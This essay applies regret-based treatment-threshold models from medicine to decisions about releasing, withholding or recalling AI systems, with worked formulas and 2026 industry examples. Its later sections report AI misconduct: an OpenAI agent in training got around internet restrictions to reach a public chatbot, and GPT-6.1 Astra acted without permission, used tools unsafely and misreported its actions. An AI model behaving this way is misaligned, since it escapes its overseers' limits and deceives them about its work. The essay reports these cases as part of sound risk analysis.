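Three-quarters of the 221 physicians in the survey described earlier, *Thinking Styles and Regret in Physicians*, were still in training. Difficulty choosing among many options was by far the strongest predictor of regret (correlation 0.67). Satisficing was weakly linked to less regret (−0.16). This link was no longer significant after Djulbegovic and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, although it was significant in a regression that included the other traits. Doctors who preferred to base their judgments on data also reported slightly less regret.

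The survey found no significant relationship between regret and intuitive thinking (−0.14), although one might expect intuitive thinkers to feel more regret because the dual-processing model treats it as a type 1 process. Trainees who preferred analytical thinking reported less regret (−0.42), but among the 56 fully trained doctors there was almost no relationship (−0.07). Djulbegovic and colleagues suggest that regret links the two types of process, because it depends on working out what would have happened otherwise. That view is sensible, but it makes it harder to justify assigning regret entirely to the type 1 half of the formula.

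The researchers also suggest that doctors who are prone to regret order too many tests. The survey did not record tests or treatments, so it cannot show this or whether these doctors have unusual thresholds. Regret and difficulty in choosing may also both come from a general tendency to worry.

### Recent work

Jacobs, Keter and Henriquez-Trujillo (2023) write that there are several methods of estimating the probability at which doctors act, but few give satisfactory results or are widely used in clinical practice. Scarffe applied his extended dual-processing model to vaccination against human papillomavirus only in a simulation, which doesn't test whether people behave as the model implies. Mittman and colleagues (2026) used treatment records to study preventive anticoagulants, but they did not measure regret or intuition, so their study cannot show whether either explains why doctors prescribed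 at a higher risk than the calculated threshold.

A study that could distinguish between the models would give doctors cases with the same benefit and harm but different probabilities. On another occasion, it would measure their regret and reliance on intuition. It would also need cases for which the models predict different choices, and would preferably use real decisions.

### Counting the same event twice

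Some of the gap between calculated and actual thresholds may come from misusing the formula. Pauker and Kassirer's threshold assumes that the probability of disease and the utilities are independent. This holds when a biopsy determines whether a patient has cancer and the utilities are chances of survival. It fails when the "disease" is the event that treatment is meant to prevent, such as a heart attack, a cancer relapse or a second clot. The formula then counts the event twice, as in the earlier rivaroxaban example.

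Djulbegovic and colleagues corrected this in 2018 by replacing the threshold for the probability of disease, H/(RRR·M), with a threshold for the risk of the event, H/RRR. Here M is the risk without treatment, RRR is the share of events that treatment prevents, and H is the harm of treatment. The correction multiplies the threshold by M.

They call this a "considerably more compelling" explanation of the gap than regret or dual processing, even though they had spent years developing both. But because M can't exceed 100%, the correction can only lower a threshold. It explains why doctors might treat at a lower probability than the formula recommends, but not why they would wait for a 95% probability of embolism. In that example, the clot is already present or absent and the utilities are deaths, so the calculation doesn't count the clot twice.

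The threshold also depends on which outcomes are counted. When Djulbegovic and colleagues counted only deaths, the rivaroxaban threshold fell to 0% because nobody in the trial had died of bleeding, and the benefit in that calculation came from a single death.

The published comparison cites guidelines that describe a five-year recurrence risk of about 30% as high, 15% as intermediate and 3% or less as low, and it concludes that the rivaroxaban thresholds, from 0.3% to 5.9% depending on the patient's preferences, cover this range. Taken literally, those thresholds cover only the lowest figure. But the trial lasted only 6 to 12 months. If 5.9% is a yearly risk that stays constant, it amounts to about 26% over five years, and the 4.4% threshold for a typical patient's preferences amounts to about 20%. Both are between the intermediate and high categories, so the agreement is better than the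 published figures suggest. The conversion is rough, since the risk of another clot falls over time.

Double counting may also have affected the three leukemia cases in the 2014 survey. Multiplying the measured ratio of benefit to harm by the measured harm gives a benefit of about 12 percentage points in each case. The 2012 transplant example had the same benefit, averaged over all patients, including those who would not have relapsed. If the survey used that figure, the benefit already included the chance of relapse, and multiplying by that chance again made treatment look worse than it was.

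Without the second multiplication, treatment is worthwhile if the harm is less than 12. Expected utility would then recommend treating the patient with a low relapse risk (harm 6) but not the one with a high risk (harm 36). Most doctors chose accordingly. In the base case, where the harm is 24, expected utility would still recommend against treatment, but 27 of the 41 doctors treated. The corrected calculation matches 83 of the 123 leukemia decisions, about as many as the regret model (81) but fewer than the dual-processing model (108).

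## Releasing or withholding an AI system

A company often cannot be sure whether an AI system it has trained is dangerous. The system might help people attack computer networks, for example, or act against its users' instructions. Let q be the probability that it is dangerous, G the gain lost by withholding a safe system, and L the loss from releasing a dangerous one. The table gives the regret of the four outcomes.

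| | System is safe | System is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | L |
| Withhold | G | 0 |

Releasing is the act, and it is the right choice if the system is safe, so G corresponds to B in the medical models and L to H. Releasing a dangerous system is an error of commission, and withholding a safe one is an error of omission. The expected regret is q·L for releasing and (1 − q)·G for withholding, so the company should release if q is below

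q = G/(G + L)

Unlike a doctor, who treats when the probability of disease is above her threshold, a company releases an AI system when the probability of danger is below its threshold. A more cautious company therefore sets a lower threshold.

The calculations below assume L = 99G, meaning that a dangerous system would do 99 times as much harm as a safe one would do good. Nobody has measured this ratio. It is convenient because it makes the expected utility threshold exactly 1%.

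### The threshold under each model

| Model, with L = 99G | Release if q is below |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, or regret proportional to the loss | 1% |
| Commission weight of 3 | 0.34% |
| Squared regret | 0.01% |
| Minimax regret, one decision for everybody | never release |
| Minimax regret, access can be divided | release to 1% of cases, whatever q is |
| Acceptable regret of 5% of L | tolerable up to 5% |
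| Acceptable regret of a fixed amount, equal to G | tolerable up to 1.01% |
| Dual-processing, γ = 0.3, felt gain 1, felt loss 3 | 0.57% |
| Dual-processing, γ = 0.3, felt gain 10, felt loss 1 | 2.9% |

A commission weight of 3 multiplies L by 3 and gives a threshold of 1/(1 + 297). Squaring the losses gives 1/(1 + 9,801), so the company would have to be about 99.99% sure that the system was safe to release it.

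Under minimax regret, the largest regret is 99G for releasing and G for withholding, so the company withholds even if the chance of danger is one in a billion. Releasing to 1% of cases lowers the largest regret only from G to 0.99G, assuming that 1% of the access causes 1% of the harm. But one skilled attacker in a small group of users could do most of the damage, and the share that minimizes the largest regret would then be even smaller.

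Acceptable regret is the only model in the table that allows release at a q far above 1% even when the decision maker has no enthusiasm for the system. As in the medical version, a tolerance set as a share of the loss gives the same limit however large the loss is. At a q of 5%, releasing has an expected regret of 4.95G and withholding 0.95G. If L were ten times larger, the limit would still be 5%, but the expected regret of releasing would be almost 50G. With a fixed tolerance equal to G, the limit is 1.01% and would fall to 0.1%. When losses can be extreme, the tolerance therefore has to be a fixed amount.

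For the dual-processing model, let G1 and L1 be the gain and loss that the decision maker feels, in units where G is 1. The threshold is

q = G/(G + L) − [γ/(2(1 − γ))]·(L1 − G1)/(G + L)

When γ is 0.3, the factor in square brackets is 0.214. Someone who feels the loss as 3 and the gain as 1 lowers the threshold by 0.43 percentage points. Someone who is excited about the launch and feels the gain as 10 and the loss as 1 raises it by 1.93 points.

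To both of these people, the loss feels far smaller than the real 99. If their feelings matched the real figures, the threshold would fall below zero at any γ above 2%, and they would never release anything. The experiments on strong emotions behind Mukherjee's model make it plausible that feelings hardly respond to the size of a loss, but nobody has measured this for AI releases. The figures of 0.57% and 2.9% therefore illustrate the direction of the effect but not its size.

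### Recalling a system that is already out

Once people are using the system, the default is to leave it available and the act is to recall it. Recalling a safe system is now the error of commission, with a loss of G, and leaving a dangerous one in use is the error of omission, with a loss of L. If the company weights the error of commission by λ, it should recall the system when q is above

q = λG/(λG + L)

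Without the weight, the threshold for recall is also 1%, so a company recalls exactly those systems it would have refused to release. With a λ of 3, the threshold is 3/102 = 2.9%. If q is between 0.34% and 2.9%, a company therefore neither releases an unreleased system nor recalls a released one. Suppose two companies have identical systems with a q of 2%, and only one has released its system. The other company withholds its system, while the first leaves its system in use and accepts an expected loss of 1.98G to avoid one of 0.98G.

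The odds at the two thresholds differ by a factor of λ², which is nine here. The average answer to Ritov and Baron's vaccine question implied a λ of about 1.8, which would make the range 0.56% to 1.8%. If λ is below one, as it was for the tuberculosis doctors who regretted omission more, the two thresholds swap places. At a λ of 0.75, a company would release a system if q was below 1.33% and recall it if q was above 0.75%, so at a q of 1% it would release the system and then recall it.

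The two thresholds can reasonably differ even without a commission weight. Customers who have built products on a system may lose more when it is withdrawn than if they had never had it, which makes G larger for a recall. The possibility of a recall also makes release safer. If a company would notice the danger and withdraw the system after a tenth of the harm, L falls to 9.9G and the release threshold rises to 9.2%. A recall doesn't offer this protection if anyone can download the system's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because the developer cannot take back the copies.

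The default option before a release is also unclear. A company that has announced a launch date may see cancelling as the act, since people tend to regret departures from the normal course of events. A λ of 3 would then favor releasing, with a threshold of 2.9% instead of 0.34%. Predicting a company's decision from λ therefore requires knowing what its managers consider normal.

### When a rival is likely to release

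A company regrets releasing a dangerous system only to the extent that withholding would have prevented the harm. Suppose that, if the company holds back, a rival will release an equally dangerous system with probability r. Withholding then prevents the harm only in the remaining cases, so L shrinks to (1 − r)·L. If G stays the same, the threshold becomes

q = G/(G + (1 − r)·L)

| Chance that a rival releases (r) | Threshold, L = 99G |
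|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 50% | 2.0% |
| 90% | 9.2% |
| 99% | 50.3% |

But G often shrinks too. If G is the benefit to the world, such as new medicines, the rival's system would also provide it, so both quantities fall by the same proportion and the threshold stays at 1%. G stays the same only if it consists of things a rival's release does not replace, such as the company's revenue or its country's lead. The argument that "someone else will do it anyway" is therefore much stronger for a company's own interests than for the public's.

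It can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose q is 5% and two companies have the same system, and each counts its own revenue as G and the whole harm as L. If each is sure the other will withhold, releasing has an expected loss of 4.95G against an expected gain of 0.95G, so both withhold. If each thinks the other is 90% likely to release, withholding prevents an expected loss of only 0.495G, so both release. Together they then gain an expected 1.9G and cause an expected loss of 4.95G, so they would be better off with an agreement to withhold that both trusted.

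Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, changed its policy in this direction in February 2026. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the formula, a close competitor means a high r. The change makes sense if G is Anthropic's position in the industry, or if Anthropic expects its own systems to be safer than those that would replace them.

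If a rival is a few months behind, withholding a system delays the harm by a few months, which is useful mainly if people use the time to prepare. Anthropic held back its Mythos models, which are good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), it had them in February 2026 but released them generally only in June, after strengthening its safeguards. Until then, only partners working on cyber defense had access. In October, Anthropic said that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits. If that is right, withholding Mythos beyond the autumn would have prevented much less harm than withholding it in the spring did.

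Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in CoinGape's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model*). These gaps are short compared with the "extra year or two" he hopes to gain by slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. In the terms used here, he thinks r is high, G is large and q can be made small.

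The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks Amodei whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. The answer would separate these reasons. If r is the obstacle, an international agreement would remove it, but if the obstacle is a large G and a small q, Amodei would oppose a pause even if everybody joined. Mowshowitz suspects the second, and also thinks the American lead over China is larger than Amodei believes.

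The r in the formula is the rival's chance of releasing *if the company holds back*, which may differ from its chance of releasing in any case. A company's restraint might encourage others to hold back, which would lower r, and its progress might push them to hurry. Amodei argues for the first effect, which he calls a "race to the top", and concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. There is a little evidence that restraint spreads, though it concerns inspection rather than withholding a system. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that after Amodei committed Anthropic in September to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that his company would do the same.

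The American government has resisted slowing down because of China. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto Romero reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal by saying "whoever wins AI wins". He also quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. Trump's phrase refers only to the loss from withholding. If losing the race were the larger possible loss, minimax regret would mean releasing every system, however dangerous, while expected utility would still require an estimate of q.

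Withholding also fails to prevent harm that a system does before release. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent that was still in training got around restrictions on its internet access and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the training run. If a share of L occurs whether or not the company releases, that share replaces r in the formula for rivals. The company should then be more willing to release a system once it is trained, but less willing to train it in the first place.

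### Calculating when to launch

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has published the most detailed expected-value calculation of this kind. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers whether and when to launch an AI that far exceeds human abilities, and counts only the interests of people who are alive now. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without the AI. With it, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch has a probability q of killing everybody, it raises life expectancy when

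(1 − q)·1,400 > 40

so q must be below 97%.

This is the formula G/(G + L) with G = 1,360 years and L = 40 years. The gain is 34 times the loss, whereas the example above assumed a loss 99 times the gain. In a second scenario, the AI adds only 20 years of life, so L is twice G and the threshold is 33%. The table applies the regret models to all three cases.

| | L = 99G | L = 2G | L = G/34 |
|---|---|---|---|
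| Expected utility | 1% | 33.3% | 97.1% |
| Commission weight of 3 | 0.34% | 14.3% | 91.9% |
| Squared regret | 0.01% | 20% | 99.9% |
| Minimax regret | never release | never release | always release |

The ratio of L to G affects the threshold much more than a commission weight of 3 does. Squared regret and minimax regret are cautious in the first two columns, but less cautious than expected utility when missing out is the larger loss. A regret model therefore favors caution about AI only if its user already believes a disaster would be much worse than a missed opportunity.

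Bostrom also uses a standard curve from health economics to model people who value extra years less the more years they have. Applying it to the simple go/no-go choice, and treating both life expectancies as certain lifespans, gives a threshold of about 93%. Squared regret gives 99.9% in the same case. Valuing extra years less makes people more careful with the life they have, while squaring regret makes them more afraid of missing 1,360 years.

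The 97% threshold depends above all on leaving out future generations. If G stays the same, the threshold is 1% or less for anyone who thinks extinction would prevent about 1,800 or more future lives, of 73 years each, for every person alive today. Those 1,800 lives would add about 134,600 life-years to that person's own 40, for a total loss of 99G. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and says he set aside the perspective that includes future people to keep the paper from growing. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in the present circumstances.

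Most of Bostrom's paper is about delaying release rather than a single yes-or-no decision. Waiting lets researchers make the AI safer, but people die in the meantime. The trade-off is easy to calculate with his assumptions of 40 and 1,400 years and, for example, a 10% risk of disaster today.

| Delay | Risk must fall from 10% to |
|---|---|
| Six weeks | 9.75% |
| One year | 7.8% |
| Two years | 5.5% |

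At these points, waiting neither raises nor lowers life expectancy. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two before models become critically capable could "greatly reduce" the risk that something goes seriously wrong. If "greatly" means halving a 10% risk, even a two-year wait would be worth it on Bostrom's assumptions, but only barely. Counting future generations would justify a much longer wait for the same reduction.

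Bostrom finds that safety progress favors an early launch if it is very fast, because a short wait is enough, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. He expects safety work to be most productive just after the AI is built, because researchers can then study the real system. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the AI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it. He warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

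He also models safety tests. The decision maker does not know the risk and considers seven values equally likely: 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99%, which average 50%. A system fails a test with a probability equal to its risk, so a pass makes the lower values more likely. One pass lowers the average to 19.6% and a second lowers it to 12.2%, while a failure on the first test would raise it to 80.4%. These figures leave out the safety work between tests, which lowers the risk itself.

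A single pass is easily enough for someone with a 33% threshold. For someone with a 1% threshold, no number of passes is enough, because the lowest value on the list is 1% and the average can never fall below it. That person would have to wait for safety work to reduce the risk. Bostrom notes that tests are useful only if decision makers let the results change what they do.

Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) presents an earlier and simpler model. It compares the risk of launching with the risk from other sources that builds up while people wait. Bostrom summarizes the result as waiting until the proportional growth of s, the chance that a launch goes well, slows to h per year, where h is the yearly risk from other sources. For example, if h is 0.1% and s is 95%, waiting is worthwhile as long as safety work adds more than about 0.1 percentage points to s each year. Binder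 was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He adds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even larger risks.

The same conflict exists between a company and the public. A company can lose no more than it is worth. If that limits its loss to 10G while society would lose 99G, the company's threshold is 9.1%, but the right threshold for society is 1%. Amodei argues in his November essay that AI companies should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Liability narrows the gap between these thresholds, but it cannot make a company pay more than its assets are worth.

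### What companies gave as their reasons

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model carried on with tasks without asking permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, and sometimes misreported what it had done, Mint reports. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and telling users what it had done, and that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

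Jain's trade-off is mostly about how the model behaves. The new model was less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* describes how hard it is to keep an agent within its limits while letting it push through obstacles. None of this gives a probability of danger or compares the harms of releasing and withholding. A standard that one option has to meet is closest to acceptable regret, which also judges each option separately. But a company that had calculated a threshold of 1% and estimated q at 2% could describe its decision in the same words.

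OpenAI made a different choice with the earlier GPT-6 Astra. In early September, it announced that the model had reached the "critical" level of its cybersecurity scale, meaning that with the right tools the model could find new vulnerabilities and attack secure systems without step-by-step human help. OpenAI released the model anyway, but only a small group of testers would get its strongest cyber functions (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*).

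Expected utility explains this better than minimax regret does. Both can recommend partial release, but minimax regret fixes the share of users without regard to who they are, while expected utility can give each group its own threshold. Suppose that for vetted security teams the loss is nine times the gain, because they are unlikely to misuse the system and have the most use for it. Their threshold is 10%, compared with 1% for the public. At a q of 5%, the company should give the functions only to the security teams. The earlier release of Mythos followed the same pattern and was limited to about 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, according to Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?*.

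The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorized attacks in simulations. OpenAI kept it available but refused to release its successor. The successor was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's own tests, so a difference in q is enough to explain the decisions, although they would also fit a commission weight and the resulting gap between release and recall.

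Amodei's September essay comes closest to estimating L. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and possibly cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If L were $300 billion, a threshold of 1% would mean that a safe system was worth about $3 billion. He doesn't estimate G or the probability of such a swarm. He describes the benefits of AI in general, including cures for most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, rather than the gain lost by holding back one model for a few months.

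In November, he objected to the idea of a fixed probability of disaster. He wrote that it was wrong to see building AI as rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice", because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. The threshold model doesn't need a fixed q, however. Each way of building and releasing a system has its own q, and a company can wait until a better one is ready. If waiting costs c and lowers the probability from q to q′, it is worthwhile when

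(q − q′)·(G + L) > c

With L = 99G, losing 5% of G to a delay is worthwhile if the delay lowers q by more than 0.05 percentage points. Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. This implies some probability at which it would stop, but he doesn't say what it is.

Anthropic's latest decisions are examples of this kind of waiting. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it had moved the start of training its next generation of models from November to January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests, improve. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to improve future ones. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that no incident caused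 the training delay, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress.

Amodei describes the losses from waiting only slightly more precisely. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race between companies that are a few months apart, and he wrote in October that holding back Mythos had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes him on "costly delays". These statements describe G as it affects Anthropic. They suggest that he compares the losses from waiting with the benefits, but they don't show how he weighs them.

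Some observers doubt that companies lose much from the delays. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic had already disclosed the training delay to investors in October, and that nobody outside the company can check either the original date or the new one. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement, although index funds were also buying the stock that day. Big Technology asked in April whether calling a model too dangerous to release had become a way to advertise the model's power or hide a shortage of computing capacity. If withholding a system improves a company's reputation, the G it loses is smaller than it appears, and its threshold for release is lower.

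In explaining these decisions, neither company gave a value for q, mentioned regret, or put G and L in the same units. Their decisions don't reveal their thresholds either, because withholding a system shows only that the company's estimate of q was above its threshold. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with an estimate of 2% and a threshold of 1%, or an estimate of 40% and a threshold of 30%. Outsiders could tell these apart only if OpenAI published its estimate of q before each decision for a series of systems, including ones it later released.

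## Whether regret should set the threshold

OpenAI and Anthropic could have given regret as their reason for holding a system back. Whether that would have been a good reason is a separate question from whether people decide that way. *Rational decision making in medicine* separates descriptive theories, about how people choose, from normative theories, about how they ought to choose. It places prescriptive theories in between, which recommend methods that should work for people with ordinary memories, emotions and amounts of time.

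Descriptive, prescriptive and normative thresholds need different support. A descriptive threshold is right if it matches what doctors do, and a prescriptive one is right if patients do better when doctors use it. A normative threshold needs an argument about what makes a choice good, and surveying doctors can't provide that argument.

Djulbegovic and his co-workers move between the three. In a 2012 paper, they presented the dual-processing threshold primarily as a description, but later in the same paper they suggested that rational action may need a new definition that covers both human intuitions about good decisions and the rules of probability. They added that they were not trying to show that either approach is superior. Tsalatsanis and colleagues go further and use a doctor's regret ratings to find the "optimal decision" for her, although nobody had yet tried their method in a clinic.

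Tuberculosis is the clearest example. *Rational decision making in medicine* gives an expected utility threshold of 2.7% and says that it rises to between 20% and 60% when regret is taken into account. But the caption of its graph calls the higher figures the doctors' *actual* threshold, which is an observation about when doctors treat. Further evidence is needed to show that regret is why they wait, and an argument is needed to show that they are right to. The evidence that regret is the reason is weak, since doctors surveyed in Rwanda and three other countries considered leaving a patient untreated the worse error.

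Normative pluralism holds that no single theory of rationality fits every situation, so doctors should match the theory to the case. Its proponents call this a moderate relativism, different from "anything goes", but they give no rule for the matching. About 55% of the strong recommendations from World Health Organization panels rested on evidence that the panels themselves rated low or very low. This is irrational by the standards of evidence-based medicine. It can be rational under the argumentative theory of reasoning, in which people reason mainly to justify themselves and persuade others, because some panel members feared that policymakers would ignore weaker wording. This theory may describe the panels well, but it doesn't help decide whether they should stop overstating the evidence.

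The choice of theory also affects how doctors are paid. Payers increasingly penalize doctors for giving too much or too little care, and the authors want those payments to depend on an explicit theory of rationality. A doctor and an insurer who chose different theories could then disagree about the same treatment and have no way to settle the disagreement.

### Reasons to count regret

One reason to count regret when setting a threshold is that it feels bad. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes the weight an outcome has in someone's choices from how good or bad it feels, which the paper calls experienced utility. In the paper's example, a man with severe amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. He forgets the shock every time, so he is indifferent between the toasters, and his choices don't reveal which is better for him. If feelings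 matter in their own right, a doctor's distress after a patient bleeds to death is also part of the outcome, although the paper does not discuss this kind of regret.

The distress seems real. *Regret and Therapeutic Decisions in Multiple Sclerosis Care* lists a Swiss survey of 460 doctors and nurses, in which regret was associated with worse insomnia and more use of sleeping pills, and an Israeli survey of 178 health workers, in which it was associated with psychological distress. Poor sleep may also make people dwell on their mistakes, so these surveys do not show how much of the harm regret causes.

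Kahneman and colleagues add a condition that weakens the argument, which is that someone must first judge felt experience to be the right standard for the decision in question. The fact that regret hurts does not settle this. They also report that people predict their feelings badly. In two experiments, participants could not predict how their taste for ice cream, yogurt or music would change over a week. The thresholds use the regret that doctors *expect*, so a doctor who overestimates it may give up benefits to her patients to avoid regret that would be milder than she expects.

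In *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict*, 43% of patients had no regret about a decision made with their doctor, 45% had mild regret and 12% had moderate to strong regret. We would need to compare these figures with the regret these patients had expected to know whether they had overestimated it.

The moment of regret a person imagines also matters. Patients who rated their pain during a colonoscopy later judged the whole procedure by its worst and last moments, and its length made almost no difference (correlation 0.03). In another experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, 69% of 32 people preferred to repeat 90 seconds with a hand in cold water rather than 60, because the water warmed slightly in the last 30 seconds. A doctor who rates her future regret may likewise picture one terrible conversation with a family and ignore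 how long the regret lasts.

The period she imagines also affects the balance between regret over acting and regret over not acting. *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets* collected answers from 2,600 people. When thinking of the past few days, 58% were more troubled by something they had done than by something they had not done, compared with 51% when thinking of their whole lives.

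A second argument is that thinking about regret makes people more careful. In a series of experiments, Reb (2008), in *Regret Aversion and Decision Process Quality*, reminded people of possible regret. These people took longer to decide in every experiment, and in three they also collected more information before choosing.

The "decoy effect" is the tendency to favor an option more once someone adds another that is clearly worse than it. *Regret salience and accountability in the decoy effect* (Connolly, Reb and Kausel, 2013) found that making regret salient removed the effect in experiments with 62 and 242 people. In the formulas, by contrast, squared regret and minimax regret can reverse the ranking of two options when someone adds a third. The experiments support using regret as a reminder to think again, but not putting it into the threshold. A doctor can imagine both mistakes vividly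 and still treat when the probability of disease is above H/(B + H).

The remaining argument is that a standard of rationality should suit human goals and limits. *Rational decision making in medicine* describes consultations of about 11 minutes, with less than two minutes to look for reliable information. A simple decision tree for admitting patients with chest pain to coronary care did better than a statistical model with 50 variables.

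This is a good argument for simple rules, but not for choosing regret over expected utility. Once B and H are known, the expected utility and regret thresholds each take one addition and one division. The dual-processing threshold also needs three quantities that are hard to measure.

The authors' stronger argument is that without emotion people have no goals, and without goals there is no rationality. A patient's regret ratings can show how bad each mistake would be for that patient, which clinical trials cannot, but an expected utility calculation can use the same ratings.

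### Counting a loss twice

If a patient dies of needless anticoagulants, the death is already part of H. Adding regret about the death seems to count it again. Whether this changes the threshold depends on how someone adds it. Suppose regret is proportional to the loss and has a weight k on top of the ordinary utilities:

value of treating = EU(treat) − k·(1 − p)·H

value of not treating = EU(do not treat) − k·p·B

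Treating is then better by

(1 + k)·[p·B − (1 − p)·H]

The threshold is still H/(B + H), because the formula multiplies both losses by 1 + k. Double counting distorts the decision only when it inflates one loss more than the other. If regret doubles only the harm of needless treatment, it has the same effect as a commission weight of 2.

A defender could fairly reply that the doctor's distress is a further loss, separate from the death, but its weight should then match how much she suffers. With the worst-case embolism figures, B is 17.5 deaths per 100 patients and H is 5. Raising the threshold from 22% to 50% requires H to equal B, so the doctors' distress would have to count as much as 12.5 deaths, or two and a half for every patient killed by needless treatment. Insomnia is a serious harm, but nobody would consider it as bad as two and a half deaths.

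### Choices that are easy to defend

Regret depends partly on how well people can justify what they did. In *The effects of action, normality, and decision carefulness on anticipated regret*, Reb and Connolly report evidence that justifiability has a broad role in how action, normality, and carefulness affect regret. In *Regret Aversion and Reason-Based Choice*, Connolly and Reb also link people's efforts to avoid regret to their need for reasons they can give for a choice.

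Searching for a justification can be useful because it may uncover a mistake. But the choice that is easiest to justify is often the usual one. If a guideline is wrong, a doctor who follows it expects less regret than one who departs from it on good evidence, but her patients do worse. Having to answer to other people may not help either. In the decoy experiments of Connolly and colleagues, it did not reduce the decoy effect and may have made it stronger.

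Doctors who judge their decisions by what happened next can also learn the wrong lesson, because patients may get worse after even the best decisions, as *Regrets Associated with Providing Healthcare* points out. *Rational decision making in medicine* cites a randomized trial by Joshua Hemmerich and colleagues in which some doctors had a patient die while they were monitoring a small aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery. Although the death did not change later patients' risk, these doctors operated on them sooner, even when guidelines advised waiting.

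In this trial, the doctors' threshold for surgery fell, as one would expect after a death that followed from not acting. Yet the authors cite the trial as consistent with a model in which an emotional experience raises the threshold for acting. Feelings can raise or lower the threshold, depending on which mistake the doctor remembers.

### Whose regret

The person who feels the regret is often not the one who bears the loss. Tsalatsanis and colleagues assume a single decision maker, the doctor in their prostate example, and leave decisions shared by doctors and patients for later work. Djulbegovic and colleagues found in their survey of physicians that doctors differ in how prone they are to regret, and a patient's treatment should not depend on how prone their doctor is to it.

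*Rational decision making in medicine* defines overuse from the patient's perspective, including care that a fully informed patient would not have wanted. On that view, a doctor's regret matters only as a sign of what the patient would lose. The doctor's own distress may deserve help, such as counseling or a talk with colleagues, but changing the next patient's treatment is a poor way to provide it.

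Using the patient's regret instead solves most of this problem for a choice such as hospice or a biopsy. It works less well when one person decides for many. A health minister or the head of an AI company cannot ask everyone affected, and their own regret may be partly about a lost election or a fall in the share price.

### Does intuition prevent overtreatment?

In 2012 Djulbegovic and colleagues also gave a practical reason for letting intuition move the threshold. They claimed that it can curb the wasteful care that very low calculated thresholds would cause, and warned of an "explosion of inappropriate and wasteful use of health care resources".

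*Rational decision making in medicine* makes the same argument about tuberculosis, saying that a treatment threshold of 2.7% can hardly be rational because most of the patients treated would not have the disease. The threshold follows from a benefit of treatment that is 36 times the harm. Suppose 100 patients each have a 5% chance of tuberculosis. Treating all of them gains 36 units for each of the five who are ill, or 180 in total, and loses one unit for each of the other 95, for a net gain of 85 units. Those 95 take drugs they don't need, but no one can tell in advance which patients they are.

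This is hard to call wasteful by the standard of benefit and harm. The paper's definition of overuse includes services that are "unlikely" to improve or lengthen life, and the drugs are unlikely to help any one of these patients, but seat belts are also unlikely to help any one wearer. If fully informed patients would refuse the drugs, the figures for B and H don't match what patients value and should be corrected.

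Calling the treatment wasteful therefore takes something that B and H leave out, and the obvious candidate is cost. Let c be the cost of treating one patient, converted into units of health. Treating is worthwhile if

p·B − (1 − p)·H > c

so the threshold is

p = (H + c)/(B + H)

Suppose B is 3.6 years of healthy life and H is 0.1, which keeps the ratio at 36. The authors put the generally accepted American limit at $50,000 to $200,000 per year of healthy life. The table shows the threshold at both ends of this range for three invented prices.

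| Cost per patient | Threshold at $50,000 per healthy year | Threshold at $200,000 per healthy year |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| $5,000 | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| $50,000 | 29.7% | 9.5% |

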